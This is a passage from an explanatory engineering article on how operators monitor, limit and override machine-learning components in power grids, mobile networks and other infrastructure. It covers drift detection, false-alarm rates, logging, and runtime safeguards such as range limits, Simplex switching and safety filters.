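# Human control of machine-learning components built into infrastructure and products

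## Learning components in products and networks

A learning component is a part of a product or network whose behaviour comes from a model trained on data. Such components now run inside power grids, mobile networks, factories, cars and medical devices, mostly out of sight of the people who depend on them. They usually do narrow tasks, such as forecasting the load on a power line or finding a pedestrian in a camera image. The supplier is the firm that builds the component or the product around it. The operator is the organisation that runs it in service, such as a grid company, and the supervisor is the person the operator assigns to watch it and step in. Much of the equipment is operational technology, the hardware and software that monitors or controls physical processes. A wrong output there can open a valve or overload a cable, so before a component goes into service, the operator needs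 to know who can stop it and how fast.

Engineers have traditionally automated pumps and breakers by writing explicit rules. They program industrial controllers in ladder logic, a notation that looks like a relay diagram. A typical rule opens a relief valve when the pressure passes a set value, and another engineer can read it and compare it with the requirement. For a learning component, the engineer chooses a type of model and a set of examples, and a training algorithm adjusts the model's parameters until its outputs fit the examples. No line in the finished file states the rule. The US National Academies' research agenda *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) treats the data as the component's real specification, but an incomplete one, because nobody can collect an example of every combination of inputs. For inputs between the examples, safety depends on the assumption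 that the model responds smoothly. Sometimes the model also learns the wrong pattern. One system for telling bears from dogs used snow in the background as evidence for a bear. Reading the code would not have exposed that, which is why verification of learned components relies so heavily on testing.

A stand-alone chatbot is also trained, but its output is text, which has no physical effect until a reader acts on it. An embedded component usually produces a number or category that other equipment or a control-room procedure takes as input. The large language models behind chatbots can also give different answers to the same question, because their builders usually add some randomness. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), which the US cybersecurity agency wrote with eight partner agencies, advises against using these models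 for safety decisions in operational technology. The distinction between chatbots and embedded components is not sharp, though. Stewart, Yockey and colleagues (2025), in *Adoption of AI in the Utility T&D Sector*, describe VoltWrite, a private generative system that the Dairyland Power Cooperative launched in the United States, and give the example of field inspectors who wear augmented-reality glasses linked to it. Most of what follows also applies to language models used within a work process like that.

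### One decision through the control loop

Suppose a grid company has a large battery beside the transformer that feeds a town, and a learning component decides when the battery charges and discharges.

1. Sensors measure the current through the transformer, the temperature of its oil and the charge in the battery.
2. The model combines these readings with the hour and the weather forecast. It predicts a heavy load half an hour ahead and proposes that the battery discharge at two megawatts.
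3. A check compares the proposal with limits that engineers set beforehand, or a person looks at it.
4. The battery's power electronics carry out the command.
5. The load on the transformer falls, and the oil slowly cools.
6. The sensors measure the new condition, and the loop starts again.

A bad result can start at any of these steps. A stuck temperature sensor will cause even a good model to produce wrong output. The check can fail too, especially if it depends on machine learning itself. The National Academies give the example of a driver-assistance system meant only for motorways, in daylight and good weather. The car needs a detector to establish that those conditions hold, and if the detector uses computer vision to look for fog, it will sometimes be wrong. A delay can also make a correct command wrong by the time it arrives.

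After the battery has discharged, the records show a moderate load on the transformer, but not what the load would have been without the battery. The component has therefore changed the data that people will later use to judge it and may use to retrain it. As a result, a month of moderate loads in the records does not by itself prove that the forecasts were good.

### Where models sit today

Industrial engineers commonly sort equipment by the Purdue model, a hierarchy that runs from devices connected directly to the physical process up to the company's office systems. CISA uses the model to sort established and potential applications by level, and the table summarizes them.

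| Purdue level | What belongs there | Use of models |
|---|---|---|
| 0: field devices | Sensors, actuators | Mainly a source of data for training |
| 1: local controllers | Programmable controllers, remote terminals | Small pre-trained models that spot local anomalies, balance loads or help to hold a safe state |
| 2: local supervisory systems | Control-room systems for one process or line | Early warning of equipment trouble |
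| 3: site-wide systems | Production management, stores of historical data | Maintenance forecasts, recommendations to staff |
| 4 and 5: enterprise | Business networks | Language models, workflow tools, analysis of exported data |

Predictive models are the most common type at levels 0 to 3. Language models are used mostly at levels 4 and 5, where a mistake must pass through more levels before it reaches a machine.

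The standard factory example is predictive maintenance at level 3, where a model uses stored temperature and vibration records to estimate which machine will need repair. CISA works through a fictional case in which the owner of an industrial generator wants 30 days' warning of failures. CISA names a modest risk, which is that a wrong prediction could lead the owner to replace equipment too early, though a missed failure would presumably cost more.

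The Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT) manages about 90% of the state's electric load. Its *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025) describes two forecasting tools in service on the power grid. One predicts how much charge the grid's batteries will hold, and the other predicts the demand of large flexible loads, meaning big consumers that can change their consumption. Both update every hour. The shortest forecast covers the next two hours in five-minute steps, and longer ones reach a day and a week ahead. The main forecast averages seven types of model, and a separate neural network adds a forecast for some extreme weather. Staff view the results on an internal web platform and use them to analyse the market. By function, these tools belong around level 3, and they do not operate any equipment by themselves.

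Written rules are not necessarily safer than machine learning. When ERCOT published its review in August 2025, it still used a rule-based method to look for faulty market prices. It called this method slow and prone to errors, and some problems could go unnoticed for more than six months. ERCOT was developing a machine-learning tool to replace it.

The Purdue levels come from industrial plants, so they fit mobile networks only loosely. A base station corresponds roughly to levels 0 and 1, and the network management system to levels 2 and 3. In one familiar application, a model forecasts the traffic in each cell, and the network saves energy by switching off some radio carriers during quiet hours and restoring them before demand returns. The network makes thousands of these decisions a night, too many for anyone to approve one at a time, and a poor forecast leaves users with slow connections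 or none.

Cars and medical devices combine the layers in a single product. In an automated car, sensing, decision and steering happen on board within fractions of a second, whereas a clinician often decides how to act on a medical imaging system's finding.

How an operator acquires a learning component also affects what the operator knows about it. Stewart and colleagues distinguish utilities that build their own models from those that buy products containing them, and note that models can also come in devices at the edge of the network, such as smart meters. Smaller utilities mostly buy products with models already in them. An operator can therefore acquire a learning component as part of something else. CISA advises operators to start with an inventory of these components and everything that relies on them.

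### Frozen and adaptive components, drift and faults

A frozen component keeps the same parameters between approved updates. The small pre-trained models in local controllers are normally frozen. An adaptive component changes its own parameters while in use, for example by correcting its load forecast each night from the day's errors. Engineers who test a frozen component therefore know that the same model will keep running until the next approved update, whereas an adaptive component may have changed since it was tested.

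Many systems that people describe as always learning are frozen in this sense. The National Academies argue that a system in an open environment must keep adapting, because it will encounter vehicles or diseases that were absent from its training data. For a new kind of vehicle, they describe collecting examples, retraining the model and adjusting the controls that depend on it. If engineers release the result as a new version, the component in the field stays frozen between releases.

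A frozen model can still become less accurate because of drift, which is a change in the data, or in the relation between inputs and outcomes, after engineers have tested the model. For example, switching to a different grade of steel may change how a factory's machines vibrate, and a maintenance model trained on the old pattern then begins to misjudge them. In a software fault, by contrast, the program departs from its specification, and engineers can usually reproduce the error and correct the code. With drift, they may find no defective code because the program does exactly what it did before.

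Poor performance in service can have other causes that look similar to operators. The National Academies list training data that never covered part of the intended conditions, and training in simulations that differ from reality. Both problems can be present on the first day of operation. The National Academies also note that errors rise when rare cases become common, because training tends to favour common cases at the expense of rare ones. Medical imaging models trained at a university hospital have this problem at hospitals with different patients, such as military veterans or people from rural areas. Statistical tests can detect some of these changes, but the test has to suit the kind of change.

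### Advice, action and the means of stepping in

A component advises when its output goes to a person or procedure that decides what happens next, and acts when its output changes the equipment directly. CISA makes a similar distinction between passive and active systems and urges caution with active ones, because a problem can grow before staff notice it.

With a human in the loop, an output takes effect only after a person approves it. With a human on the loop, the component acts by itself while a person watches and can intervene. The supervisor of the transformer battery is in the loop if she confirms each discharge, and on the loop if she watches a screen and can switch the battery to manual. Usage varies, and CISA also applies "human in the loop" to systems that involve a person only when a threshold is crossed. The label alone does not determine how much control she has. Someone who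 approves every proposal within a second adds little to automatic operation, and experiments on human performance are directly relevant to how often that happens.

In an override, a person or a separate system replaces or blocks the component's output. A fallback is the conventional method, earlier model or manual procedure that takes over when the operator withdraws the component. For the battery, it might be a fixed timetable, which is less efficient than the model but well understood. An override needs a fallback because the load on the transformer still has to be managed after the model is withdrawn.

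Both should bring the whole system to a safe state, one it can stay in without causing harm. The ISO/IEC technical specification *Controllability of automated artificial intelligence systems* (2024) excludes any state that leads to loss of control or about which people are uncertain. Which state is safe depends on the system. A machine tool can usually stop, but a car that stops in the fast lane of a motorway is not safe, and a mobile network that switches itself off also cuts off emergency calls.

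### Controllability and the time condition

An ISO/IEC specification sets two conditions for controllability. The system must give a controller enough information about its state to control it, and it must accept and carry out instructions that change that state. The controller is outside the learning component and can be a person or another technical system. The specification classes a system as out of control when it can no longer receive or execute workable instructions, even if the only cause is a broken communication link.

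Neither condition says how quickly any of this must happen, although the specification recommends that control change hands within a reasonable time. In a physical system the deadline is often the hardest part, so controllability needs three abilities: to know the component's condition, to change what it does, and to do so before harm occurs. The third gives a simple inequality:

detection time + diagnosis time + intervention time < time to harm

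The three times on the left follow one another, and both their sum and the time to harm are counted from the moment something goes wrong. In the transformer example, with assumed figures, a bad forecast makes the battery charge at the evening peak and overloads the transformer, which can tolerate the overload for 15 minutes. An alarm appears after 2 minutes. The supervisor needs 5 minutes to work out that the component is responsible, and 3 more to switch the battery to manual and bring the load down. The total is 2 + 5 + 3 = 10 minutes, which leaves a margin of 5. If there are so many other alarms that she notices this one only 8 minutes after the overload begins, the total becomes 16 minutes, which is longer than the transformer can tolerate, even though the other two steps take no longer than before.

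Nuclear engineers have done this kind of sum for decades. For manual actions during a fire, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC)'s *Demonstrating the Feasibility and Reliability of Operator Manual Actions* (2007) counts fetching tools, walking to the equipment and checking that the action worked as part of the implementation time. It also separates feasible actions from reliable ones. A crew that succeeds within the available time in one attempt out of three has shown that the action is feasible. Reliability requires different crews to succeed repeatedly under varying conditions, so one successful ten-minute drill at the transformer would be weak evidence of it. The NRC timeline starts at the first sign of fire and leaves out any earlier, unnoticed growth. For learning components, that earlier period can be the longest, because drift may give no sign for weeks.

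If the component issues a command every five seconds, it issues 120 during the supervisor's ten minutes. She can still act in time if the transformer tolerates their combined effect for 15 minutes, because her deadline depends on how quickly harm develops rather than how often the component issues commands. But if one wrong command can do damage within ten seconds, as may happen where a component controls voltage or steers a car, ten minutes is 60 times too long, and training the supervisor cannot close that gap. Detection and the first response then have to be automatic. People keep control at a slower level by setting the limits in advance and deciding afterwards whether the component may continue.

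Other safety-critical fields explicitly divide actions between operators and automatic systems. In the United States, the NRC's *Criteria for Safety-Related Operator Actions* records an issue identified in 1978 about how much time operators need for a safety action and whether the plant must perform it automatically instead. A nuclear standard listed in the GlobalSpec catalogue sets requirements for making that choice. Car makers use the fault tolerant time interval, the shortest time from a fault in an electrical or electronic system to a possible hazardous event. A car's safety mechanisms must detect the fault and react within that interval. *Process Improvements for Determining Fault Tolerant Time Intervals* (2024) notes that engineers can record definitively when a fault occurs but rely on subjective judgement to say when the hazardous event begins. The time available is therefore often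 an estimate, and any safety margin calculated from it is only as reliable as that estimate.

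## Monitoring for failure and drift

Detection is the first term in the time condition, and for a learning component it is often the hardest to estimate. Other equipment can detect a crashed program within seconds because its output stops, but a model that has drifted keeps producing plausible numbers at the usual rate. The operator can check the component's inputs, its outputs, and the outcomes, meaning what then happens in the physical system. Only outcomes show directly whether the component was right, but the operator learns them last and sometimes not at all.

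### Inputs, outputs and outcomes

Input checks give the earliest warning because they can run before the model does. For the transformer battery, a check could flag an oil temperature that has not moved for an hour, or a heatwave hotter than any day in the training data. Some of these warnings do not matter, since a model may handle an unfamiliar input well. A more serious weakness is that input checks cannot detect a change in how the inputs relate to what the model predicts. Suppose a load forecast uses only the hour and the weather, and an electricity retailer introduces a cheap night tariff that leads thousands of households to start charging their cars at eleven in the evening. The forecast is then wrong every night, but input checks miss the problem because the hour and weather data look the same as before.

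Watching the outputs does not help in this case either. A frozen component with no randomness always gives the same output for the same input, so its outputs keep their usual pattern as long as its inputs do. Output checks are better at finding a proposal to discharge an empty battery, or a forecast that doubles between one run and the next. The operator can also run a simpler method alongside the model and watch the gap between them. If a forecast averages several models, as ERCOT's does, the spread of their individual results provides a similar signal. However, models trained on the same history tend to make the same mistakes, and after the tariff change they might all predict the same wrong load.

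Engineers could detect the tariff problem from outcomes by the next morning, because they can score a load forecast as soon as the forecast hour has passed. A maintenance model takes longer to check. If it is supposed to give 30 days' warning, as in CISA's generator example, a false "all clear" can stand for 30 days before a breakdown disproves it. Breakdowns are also rare. In a fleet with 12 failures a year, a model that normally misses one in ten would be expected to miss 0.3 failures per quarter. If it deteriorated and missed three in ten, the expected number would rise to 0.9. One missed failure in a quarter would fit either rate, and even over a full year the expected number of misses would rise only from 1.2 to 3.6.

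Sometimes a component's own success removes the evidence needed to judge it, as with the transformer battery. When a model predicts that a bearing will fail and the owner replaces it, nobody learns whether the old bearing would have lasted. In medicine, doctors usually follow up the scans that a model marks as suspicious, so they find its false alarms much sooner than the tumours it missed. Operators can recover part of the missing evidence at extra cost. They can dismantle a sample of replaced bearings, ask a second radiologist to read a random selection of scans marked clear, or run the battery on its fixed timetable on a few randomly chosen days and compare the results. The battery test should be limited to days when the timetable is known to be safe for the transformer, so it provides little evidence about the most dangerous evenings.

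Mobile networks can use a model to estimate a phone's position from radio measurements, but the operator may never learn the phone's true position. In *AI/ML in 3GPP 5G Advanced*, Taksande, Kiran and colleagues (2025) describe how the core network monitors such a model and may retrain it or switch to another positioning method. They also note that data sensed from the radio environment may lack the labels that would make them useful. For positioning, the label would be the phone's true position. An operator could put test phones at surveyed points, but this would mostly show how accurate the model is at those points.

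### Two tests for a shift

The population stability index (PSI) compares the distribution of a quantity now with its distribution in a reference period, usually the training or test data. Credit-scoring analysts made it popular, and it works for any input or output that can be sorted into bins. If q is the share of readings that fell into a bin in the reference period and p is the share now, then

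PSI = sum over all bins of (p − q) × ln(p/q)

Suppose half of the transformer's load readings used to lie below 20 megawatts and half above, and now 70% lie below and 30% above. The lower bin contributes 0.2 × ln(1.4), or about 0.067, and the upper bin contributes −0.2 × ln(0.6), or about 0.102. The index is their sum, about 0.17. By a common rule of thumb, a value under 0.1 means little change and a value over 0.25 means a large one, so 0.17 would warrant a closer look.

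Those limits do not depend on the number of readings, although chance variation in the index does. Even when nothing has changed, two samples rarely fill the bins in exactly the same proportions. With a very large reference sample, the average PSI from chance alone is roughly the number of bins minus one, divided by the number of new readings. A sensor that reports every 15 minutes gives 96 readings a day. With ten bins, chance alone produces an average PSI of 9/96, or about 0.09, and the index would pass 0.1 on more than a third of days when nothing has changed. Using a week of readings lowers the average to about 0.013, but the operator then has to wait a week. These figures assume that the readings are independent, which successive load readings are not.

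The index has other limitations. It measures one variable at a time, so it misses a change in the relationship between two inputs if each input's own distribution stays the same. For example, it would miss a shift in high load from hot days to cold ones. It also misses changes within a bin. The formula fails when a bin is empty, so analysts usually merge bins or add a small constant. The reference period has to match the season and day of the week, or normal variation, such as the difference between Sundays and weekdays, will show up as drift.

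The cumulative sum test, or CUSUM, looks at readings in order and adds up small excesses that would be unremarkable one by one. The statistician E. S. Page published it in 1954 for quality control in factories. Its running total is

S_t = max(0, S_(t−1) + x_t − μ − k)

Here x_t is the newest reading, μ is the normal average, and k is an allowance for ordinary variation. The total S_t starts at zero and never falls below it. An alarm sounds when S_t exceeds a limit h.

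Suppose a load forecast has an average error of 4% in normal operation, and the engineers choose k = 1 and h = 5. Each new error then raises a running total by the amount it exceeds 5% (4 + k), or lowers it by the shortfall, though never below zero. Errors of 3, 6, 7, 5 and 8% give totals of 0, 1, 3, 3 and 6, so the alarm sounds at the fifth reading, when the total exceeds h. A 10% limit on each single error would not have triggered an alarm.

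The value of k determines which changes the test can find. If the average error rises from 4% to 6%, the total grows by about one point per reading and passes the limit after about six readings. If the average rises only to 4.5%, the total tends to sink back towards zero, and the test may take a very long time to react. A higher h reduces false alarms but delays real ones. For independent, normally distributed readings, engineers often set k at half a standard deviation and h at five standard deviations. The test then takes about 10 readings to find a rise of one standard deviation and raises a false alarm about once in 930 readings, or roughly every ten days with a reading every 15 minutes.

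Both tests are old and mathematically well understood, but it is much less clear how well operators can use them on live systems. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), draws on 87 papers and three workshops held in 2025. It lists drift detection and how often to monitor among the open challenges, and describes validated methods for monitoring after deployment as still at an early stage. The report focuses on generative AI and collects expert views instead of measuring how any detector performs. It is reasonable evidence that practitioners lack agreed methods, but a grid company could not use it to decide which test to buy.

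### Channel prediction in a mobile network

Mobile networks are unusually well suited to monitoring because the true outcome can arrive within a fraction of a second. The radio channel is the path between a base station and a phone, including every reflection from walls and vehicles. The phone measures the channel and sends back a description of it, called channel state information (CSI). The base station uses this to shape its transmission so that the signals from its many antennas add up at the phone.

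The radio channel may have changed by the time the base station uses a phone's report on it. *AI/ML Life-Cycle Management for Interoperable AI-Native RAN* (Huang, Fan Chiang and colleagues, 2025) gives a typical interval of 40 to 160 milliseconds between reports. A car travelling at 120 km/h covers 1.3 to 5.3 metres in that time, which is many wavelengths at the usual frequencies. More frequent reports would take up more radio capacity.

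Prediction is one way around this problem. *An Overview of the 3GPP Study on Artificial Intelligence* (2023) describes a model in the phone that uses a sequence of past measurements to predict the channel at a future moment. 3GPP, the international body that writes mobile-network standards, studied the idea in Release 18 of its specifications and, according to *AI/ML for Mobile Networks* (2026), included it in the binding part of Release 19. 3GPP's overall description of the radio network, *38.300 v19.3.0*, supports this kind of prediction only with a model on the phone's side. A base station can therefore depend on the output of a model supplied by another firm.

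A monitored prediction goes through these steps:

1. The base station sends a reference signal, a known pattern from which the phone can measure the channel.
2. The phone's model combines this measurement with earlier ones and predicts the channel a short time ahead.
3. The phone reports the prediction, and the base station shapes its transmission accordingly.
4. The base station sends another reference signal at the moment that the prediction was for, and the phone measures the real channel.
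5. The phone or the base station compares the two and calculates a score.
6. The base station decides whether to keep using the model.

The score is the squared generalised cosine similarity (SGCS). It compares the true vector w, which lists how the base station should weight each antenna, with the predicted vector v:

SGCS = |v^H w|² / (‖v‖² ‖w‖²)

The term v^H w is the inner product of the two vectors, which for real numbers means multiplying them entry by entry and adding the results. The H matters only for complex numbers, which actual channels require. The double bars stand for a vector's length. If the true vector is (1, 0) and the predicted one is (0.8, 0.6), the inner product is 0.8 and both lengths are 1, so the score is 0.8² = 0.64. A score of 1 means that the directions agree exactly, and 0 means that they are at right angles. With one receiving antenna and no interference, a score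 of 0.64 means that the phone receives 64% of the power that a perfect prediction would have delivered.

The score ignores length, so a prediction of (8, 6) would also get 0.64. This is acceptable when the vector is used only to aim a signal. When channel strength also matters, engineers can use the normalised mean square error, which is 0.40 for the prediction of (0.8, 0.6). Neither number measures what users experience, and *AI/ML for Mobile Networks* lists system-level performance as a separate thing to evaluate.

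Speed has a large effect on how well these models work. *On the Combination of AI and Wireless Technologies* (2024) reports performance losses between 2.01% and 76.85% for channel prediction across various pairings of phone speeds from 10 to 120 km/h. With a range that wide, the average score for all phones in a cell could look acceptable while predictions for phones on a passing train are very poor. Monitoring by speed group would show the difference, though each group would have fewer readings.

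### What the phone reports, and who decides

For a model in the phone, 3GPP has the base station start the monitoring and make the decisions. The phone can send either its measurements, from which the base station calculates a score, or a score it has calculated itself. The rules for channel prediction follow the same principles. For beam prediction, where a model predicts which of several transmission directions will be strongest, a 3GPP working-group document describes a shorter report in which the phone sends only the number of its last M predictions that were accurate.

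To illustrate the difference in signalling, suppose the base station has 32 antennas and each entry of the vector takes 16 bits. The prediction is already part of normal traffic, so monitoring adds only the additional data the phone sends.

| What the phone sends | Extra bits in the example | What the base station can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| The measured channel | 32 × 16 = 512 per check | Calculate any score and see what kind of error occurred |
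| A calculated score | 8 per check | Follow the trend and apply its own limit |
| A count of accurate predictions (beam prediction) | 3 for seven checks together | See how often the model succeeded, but not how badly it failed |

Real networks compress channel reports, so the gap is smaller in practice. All three also need the extra reference signals in step 4, which take up radio capacity even if the phone sends nothing back. A network that checked every prediction would lose much of the intended saving, so operators have to check a sample.

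The reports that use fewer resources also require more trust in the phone. Release 19 makes SGCS a standard phone measurement. For phones that combine several receivers, ETSI's *TS 138 215 V19.1.0* (2025), the European edition of the 3GPP text, requires the reported score to be no lower than the lowest value among the receivers and no higher than the highest. If one receiver gives 0.60 and another 0.90, the phone may report any number in that range. With a limit of 0.70, two phones in identical conditions could both follow the standard, and one would pass while the other failed. The core of Release 19 was finished in 2025, but according to Huang and colleagues, work on performance evaluation and conformance tests for phones continues through 2026.

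How quickly the network reacts also depends on whether the network or the phone starts the return from the model to the conventional method. A contribution to another 3GPP working group distinguishes three arrangements when discussing how long that return may take. In the first, the network starts the process and decides. In the second, the network decides, but only after the phone starts the process by sending a message. In the third, the network starts the process, but the phone decides and reports its decision, which leaves the judgement to the phone's supplier. For channel and beam prediction, the base station decides, according to the published description.

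The base station then needs a rule for turning scores into a decision. A common rule is to wait for N failures in a row. Suppose a score below 0.70 counts as a failure, N is 3, and the network checks every 160 milliseconds. Scores of 0.92, 0.64, 0.66 and 0.61 would trigger the rule at the fourth check, 320 milliseconds after the first failure. The base station could then fall back to ordinary channel reports.

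A count over a window of recent checks can catch intermittent failures that the rule of consecutive failures misses. Huang and colleagues describe the accuracy measure for beam prediction as the share of the N most recent checks in which at least one of the best measured beams was among those predicted. A model that repeatedly fails twice and then succeeds once is wrong two thirds of the time, but it never fails three times in a row, so the rule of consecutive failures would leave it running indefinitely. Any window of eight checks would contain at least five failures.

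Drift can go undetected even when a model's score is measured perfectly. Huang and colleagues simulated CSI compression, a related task in which the phone shortens its channel report and the base station reconstructs it. They trained one model for a dense city environment with low antennas and another for a wider area with high antennas, then moved the simulated phone from the first environment to the second. Switching to the second model raised the score by about 10%. But the score could also rise with the old model still in place, because the new environment had simpler channels, so an alarm triggered by a falling score would not have gone off.

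That result shows that a good score means only that the model is doing well compared with its past. The operator also needs to know how it compares with the best alternative available today. Catching a case like this also requires comparing the inputs with the training data or running a second model on a sample of the traffic. The simulation was a narrow test, with one abrupt change and a suitable replacement already trained. It shows that the problem can occur, but not how often it does in real networks, where environments blend into each other and the right replacement may not exist.

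### False alarms

A 1% chance of a false alarm per check sounds strict. A component that is checked every 15 minutes, however, goes through 96 checks a day and 9,600 in 100 days. If one real fault occurs in that period and the detector is certain to catch it, the operator can expect

9,600 × 0.01 = 96 false alarms for 1 real one

When an alarm sounds, the probability that something is wrong is therefore 1 in 97, or about 1%. This can happen even with an excellent detector, because faults are so rare compared with checks that a small error rate on normal readings produces far more false alarms than real ones. Staff who receive 96 false alarms in a row are unlikely to respond quickly to the next alarm. To get one false alarm for each real one, the error rate would have to fall to about 0.01% per check.

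Waiting for three consecutive failures before raising an alarm greatly reduces false alarms, at least in theory. If each check has a 1% chance of a false alarm and false alarms are independent, the chance of three in a row is 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01, or one in a million. At 96 checks a day, that is one false alarm in about 28 years. A company with 10,000 such components would still get roughly one a day, which is manageable for a company of that size.

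If the detector flags a fault at every check, the rule delays the alarm by two checks, or 30 minutes. The transformer in the earlier example tolerated an overload for only 15 minutes, so it might already be damaged when the alarm sounded. The delay hardly matters for a maintenance model, since the bearing has weeks left. For channel prediction, with a check every 160 milliseconds, the delay is about a third of a second.

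Subtle faults take longer still to detect, because one passed check resets the count. If a subtle fault makes each check fail with a probability of 50%, a rule that requires a single failure detects it after two checks on average, or half an hour. A rule that requires three failures in a row takes 14 checks, or three and a half hours. The three-failure rule therefore works best on severe faults, which people might have noticed anyway.

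The 28-year calculation also assumes that false alarms are independent, which is usually untrue. Whatever causes a false alarm at noon is often still present at 12:15. On an unusually hot public holiday, a load detector may give false alarms all afternoon. In the mobile network, a bus that blocks the signal for one second disrupts about six checks in a row.

The effect is large even with moderate correlation. If the overall rate stays at 1% but each false alarm has a 50% chance of being followed by another, the 96 false alarms in 100 days come in about 48 clusters, averaging two alarms each. A quarter of the clusters reach three alarms, so the rule produces about 12 false alarms for each real fault. That is an eightfold improvement on 96, compared with a factor of about 10,000 if false alarms were independent.

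Spacing the checks further apart reduces the correlation but adds delay. The operator can instead require two different signals to agree, such as an input check and an output check, which avoids waiting for further readings. If each check has a false alarm rate of 1% and the two are independent, their false alarms coincide about once in 100 days. Independence is again doubtful when both signals depend on the same sensor. The combination would also miss the night tariff, since neither inputs nor outputs changed.

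Engineers can estimate a detector's false-alarm rate with little guesswork by replaying it on several months of recorded normal operation and counting how often it would have raised an alarm. The recording includes real holidays and sensor glitches, along with any correlation they cause. It has to be long enough, because a detector that stays silent through a 100-day replay could still easily have a true rate of one false alarm every two months.

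### Logging inputs and outputs

A replay is possible only if someone has kept the data. For each decision, a useful log contains the time, the inputs as the model received them, the model's version and output, and the command that the equipment carried out. The command can differ from the output because a limit or a supervisor may have changed what the model proposed. If the log contains only the proposal, engineers will blame the model for results it did not cause, or credit it with good results that were due to the supervisor's correction. Engineers add the outcome to the log once they know it, perhaps weeks later, so it needs an identifier that links it to the right decision.

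With a frozen component and its exact inputs, engineers can rerun a decision and find out whether the model or its data caused an error. For an adaptive component, they also need the parameters it had at the time, which means saving a copy of the model regularly or recording every change to it.

The volume of data limits how many records operators can keep. A battery controller that issues a command every five seconds makes 17,280 decisions a day. At one kilobyte each, they take up about 17 megabytes, which any company can store. A phone that predicts its channel every 40 milliseconds makes over two million predictions in a day of continuous use. At 200 bytes each, one phone would generate more than 400 megabytes, and a network serves millions of phones. Operators of such systems have to keep summaries and samples instead of full records.

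The sample should include quiet periods. A log that covers only the periods around alarms omits the faults that the detector missed, and engineers cannot use it to estimate the false alarm rate. Storing a small random sample of all decisions, along with full records around alarms, solves both problems. Positions and channel measurements can reveal where a person was, and Taksande and colleagues list user consent among the safeguards for collecting data from phones.

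Rao and colleagues name logging across distributed infrastructure as a separate challenge. In the battery example, the sensor, the model and the power electronics may each keep a log with its own clock. If two of the clocks differ by one minute, an engineer who matches the records by time will pair each command with the result of one sent 12 commands earlier or later. A model that was working correctly may then appear to react before the load changes, or far too late. Passing a shared decision number along with each command avoids the problem, but equipment from different suppliers often has no field for it.

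## Limits on a component's actions

Even with good monitoring, a component can be wrong for some time before anyone notices. Engineers can limit the damage in the meantime by placing a check between the model and the equipment. The check only has to determine whether a proposed command could do harm, which is usually much simpler than determining whether the model is right. This allows a grid company, for example, to use a model even if nobody on its staff can explain it.

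The alternative is to prove that the model always behaves safely. The National Academies describe proofs that an image classifier withstands certain small changes to its input, but the proofs cover only narrow classes of change and do not scale to large neural networks. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) proposes basing the safety case on the system around the model, so that engineers do not have to trust the model itself.

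### Ranges, rates and rules

The simplest limit is a fixed range. Suppose the transformer battery may charge or discharge at no more than 2 megawatts. If a corrupted input causes the model to output 20, the controller sends 2. The check is a line or two of ordinary code, and an engineer can test it completely.

A rate limit restricts how fast a command may change. Suppose the charging power may rise by only 0.1 megawatts a minute, and the transformer can carry 1 megawatt more before it overloads. After a wrong command to charge at full power, the overload starts 10 minutes later than it would have without the limit. This gives the supervisor extra time only if the unexpected charging triggers an alarm. If the alarm goes off only when the transformer overloads, it also goes off 10 minutes later, and she has no more time to respond than she would without the limit.

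Rate limits slow down correct commands too. If the same limit applied to discharging, the battery would need 20 minutes to reach full power. A model that forecasts half an hour ahead can start discharging early, but the battery could not respond in time to a sudden surge in load. Engineers can reduce this delay by setting a different rate for each direction, so that charging builds up slowly but can stop at once.

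Neither limit depends on circumstances. Charging at 2 megawatts may be harmless at 3 a.m. and dangerous at 6 p.m. A rule check compares the command with the current state of the system. For example, it might block all charging while the transformer is above 80% of its rated load.

Engineers also have to decide what happens after a command fails the check. Repeating the last accepted command is safe only if that command still suits the conditions. Correcting each value separately can produce a combination that nobody proposed. For example, if a model proposes three pumps for a large flow of water, and a rule cuts the number to one without reducing the flow, the correction overloads the remaining pump.

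### Handing control to a simpler controller

In the Simplex architecture, a monitor can take control away from the model altogether. According to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), engineers originally developed it to test new controllers on safety-critical systems and to update controllers while they were running. It combines an advanced controller that performs well but has no safety guarantee, a simple controller that engineers can verify is safe, and a monitor that chooses between them. In the version that *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) describes, the monitor switches to the simple controller when the advanced controller's actions may lead to unsafe behaviour, and switches back when the system is safe and stable.

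The two controllers should work differently, because a second copy of the model would probably fail in the same situations. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) cites such shared faults as the reason for using different algorithms or sensors.

The monitor has to switch while the simple controller can still recover. Suppose the level in a tank must never pass 100 and full inflow raises it by 2 units a minute. The simple controller closes the inlet valve, which takes 3 minutes, and the flow falls steadily to zero as it closes. The level rises by another 3 units in that time. The monitor reads the level once a minute, so the tank can gain 2 more units before the monitor reacts. The highest safe switching level is therefore

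100 − 3 − 2 = 95

If the engineers had chosen 99, the level could reach 104 even though the simple controller worked correctly. The right switching level also changes with conditions. It drops to 92 with a worn valve that takes 6 minutes to close, and rises to 98.75 with a supply pipe that can deliver only a quarter of the usual flow. A fixed switching level has to allow for the worst case, so on most days it restricts the advanced controller more than necessary.

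The automatic ground-collision avoidance system on F-16 fighter aircraft uses a similar principle, with the pilot in place of the advanced controller. It repeatedly calculates a pull-up manoeuvre and takes over when further delay would bring the aircraft too close to the ground.

A controller's region of attraction is the set of states from which it can bring the system back to its target. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for mobile robots that follow a path. The method constructs a region for the current conditions while the robot is running, instead of relying on one fixed region, and it can switch between several verified controllers during a recovery. The researchers report that the robot stayed safe when they deliberately introduced faults and when the advanced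 controller was a model trained to imitate recorded behaviour. The fault tests cover only the faults that the researchers thought to introduce. Following a known path is also a relatively easy case, because a few quantities such as position and heading describe most of what matters.

Engineers need a separate rule for switching back. If the tank's monitor switched at 95 in both directions, control could alternate between the two controllers every few minutes. Switching back only when the level has fallen to 90 would prevent that. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture* notes that each system needs its own switching rule, so a supplier cannot sell the same monitor for every plant.

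### Changing an action as little as possible

A safety filter keeps the model in control but corrects individual actions. If a proposed action is safe, the filter passes it on unchanged. Otherwise, it substitutes the closest action that is safe. To do this, it needs a function h(x) that measures how far the system's state x is from the limit. The function is positive inside the safe region, zero at the limit and negative outside. The filter then allows only actions that satisfy the barrier condition:

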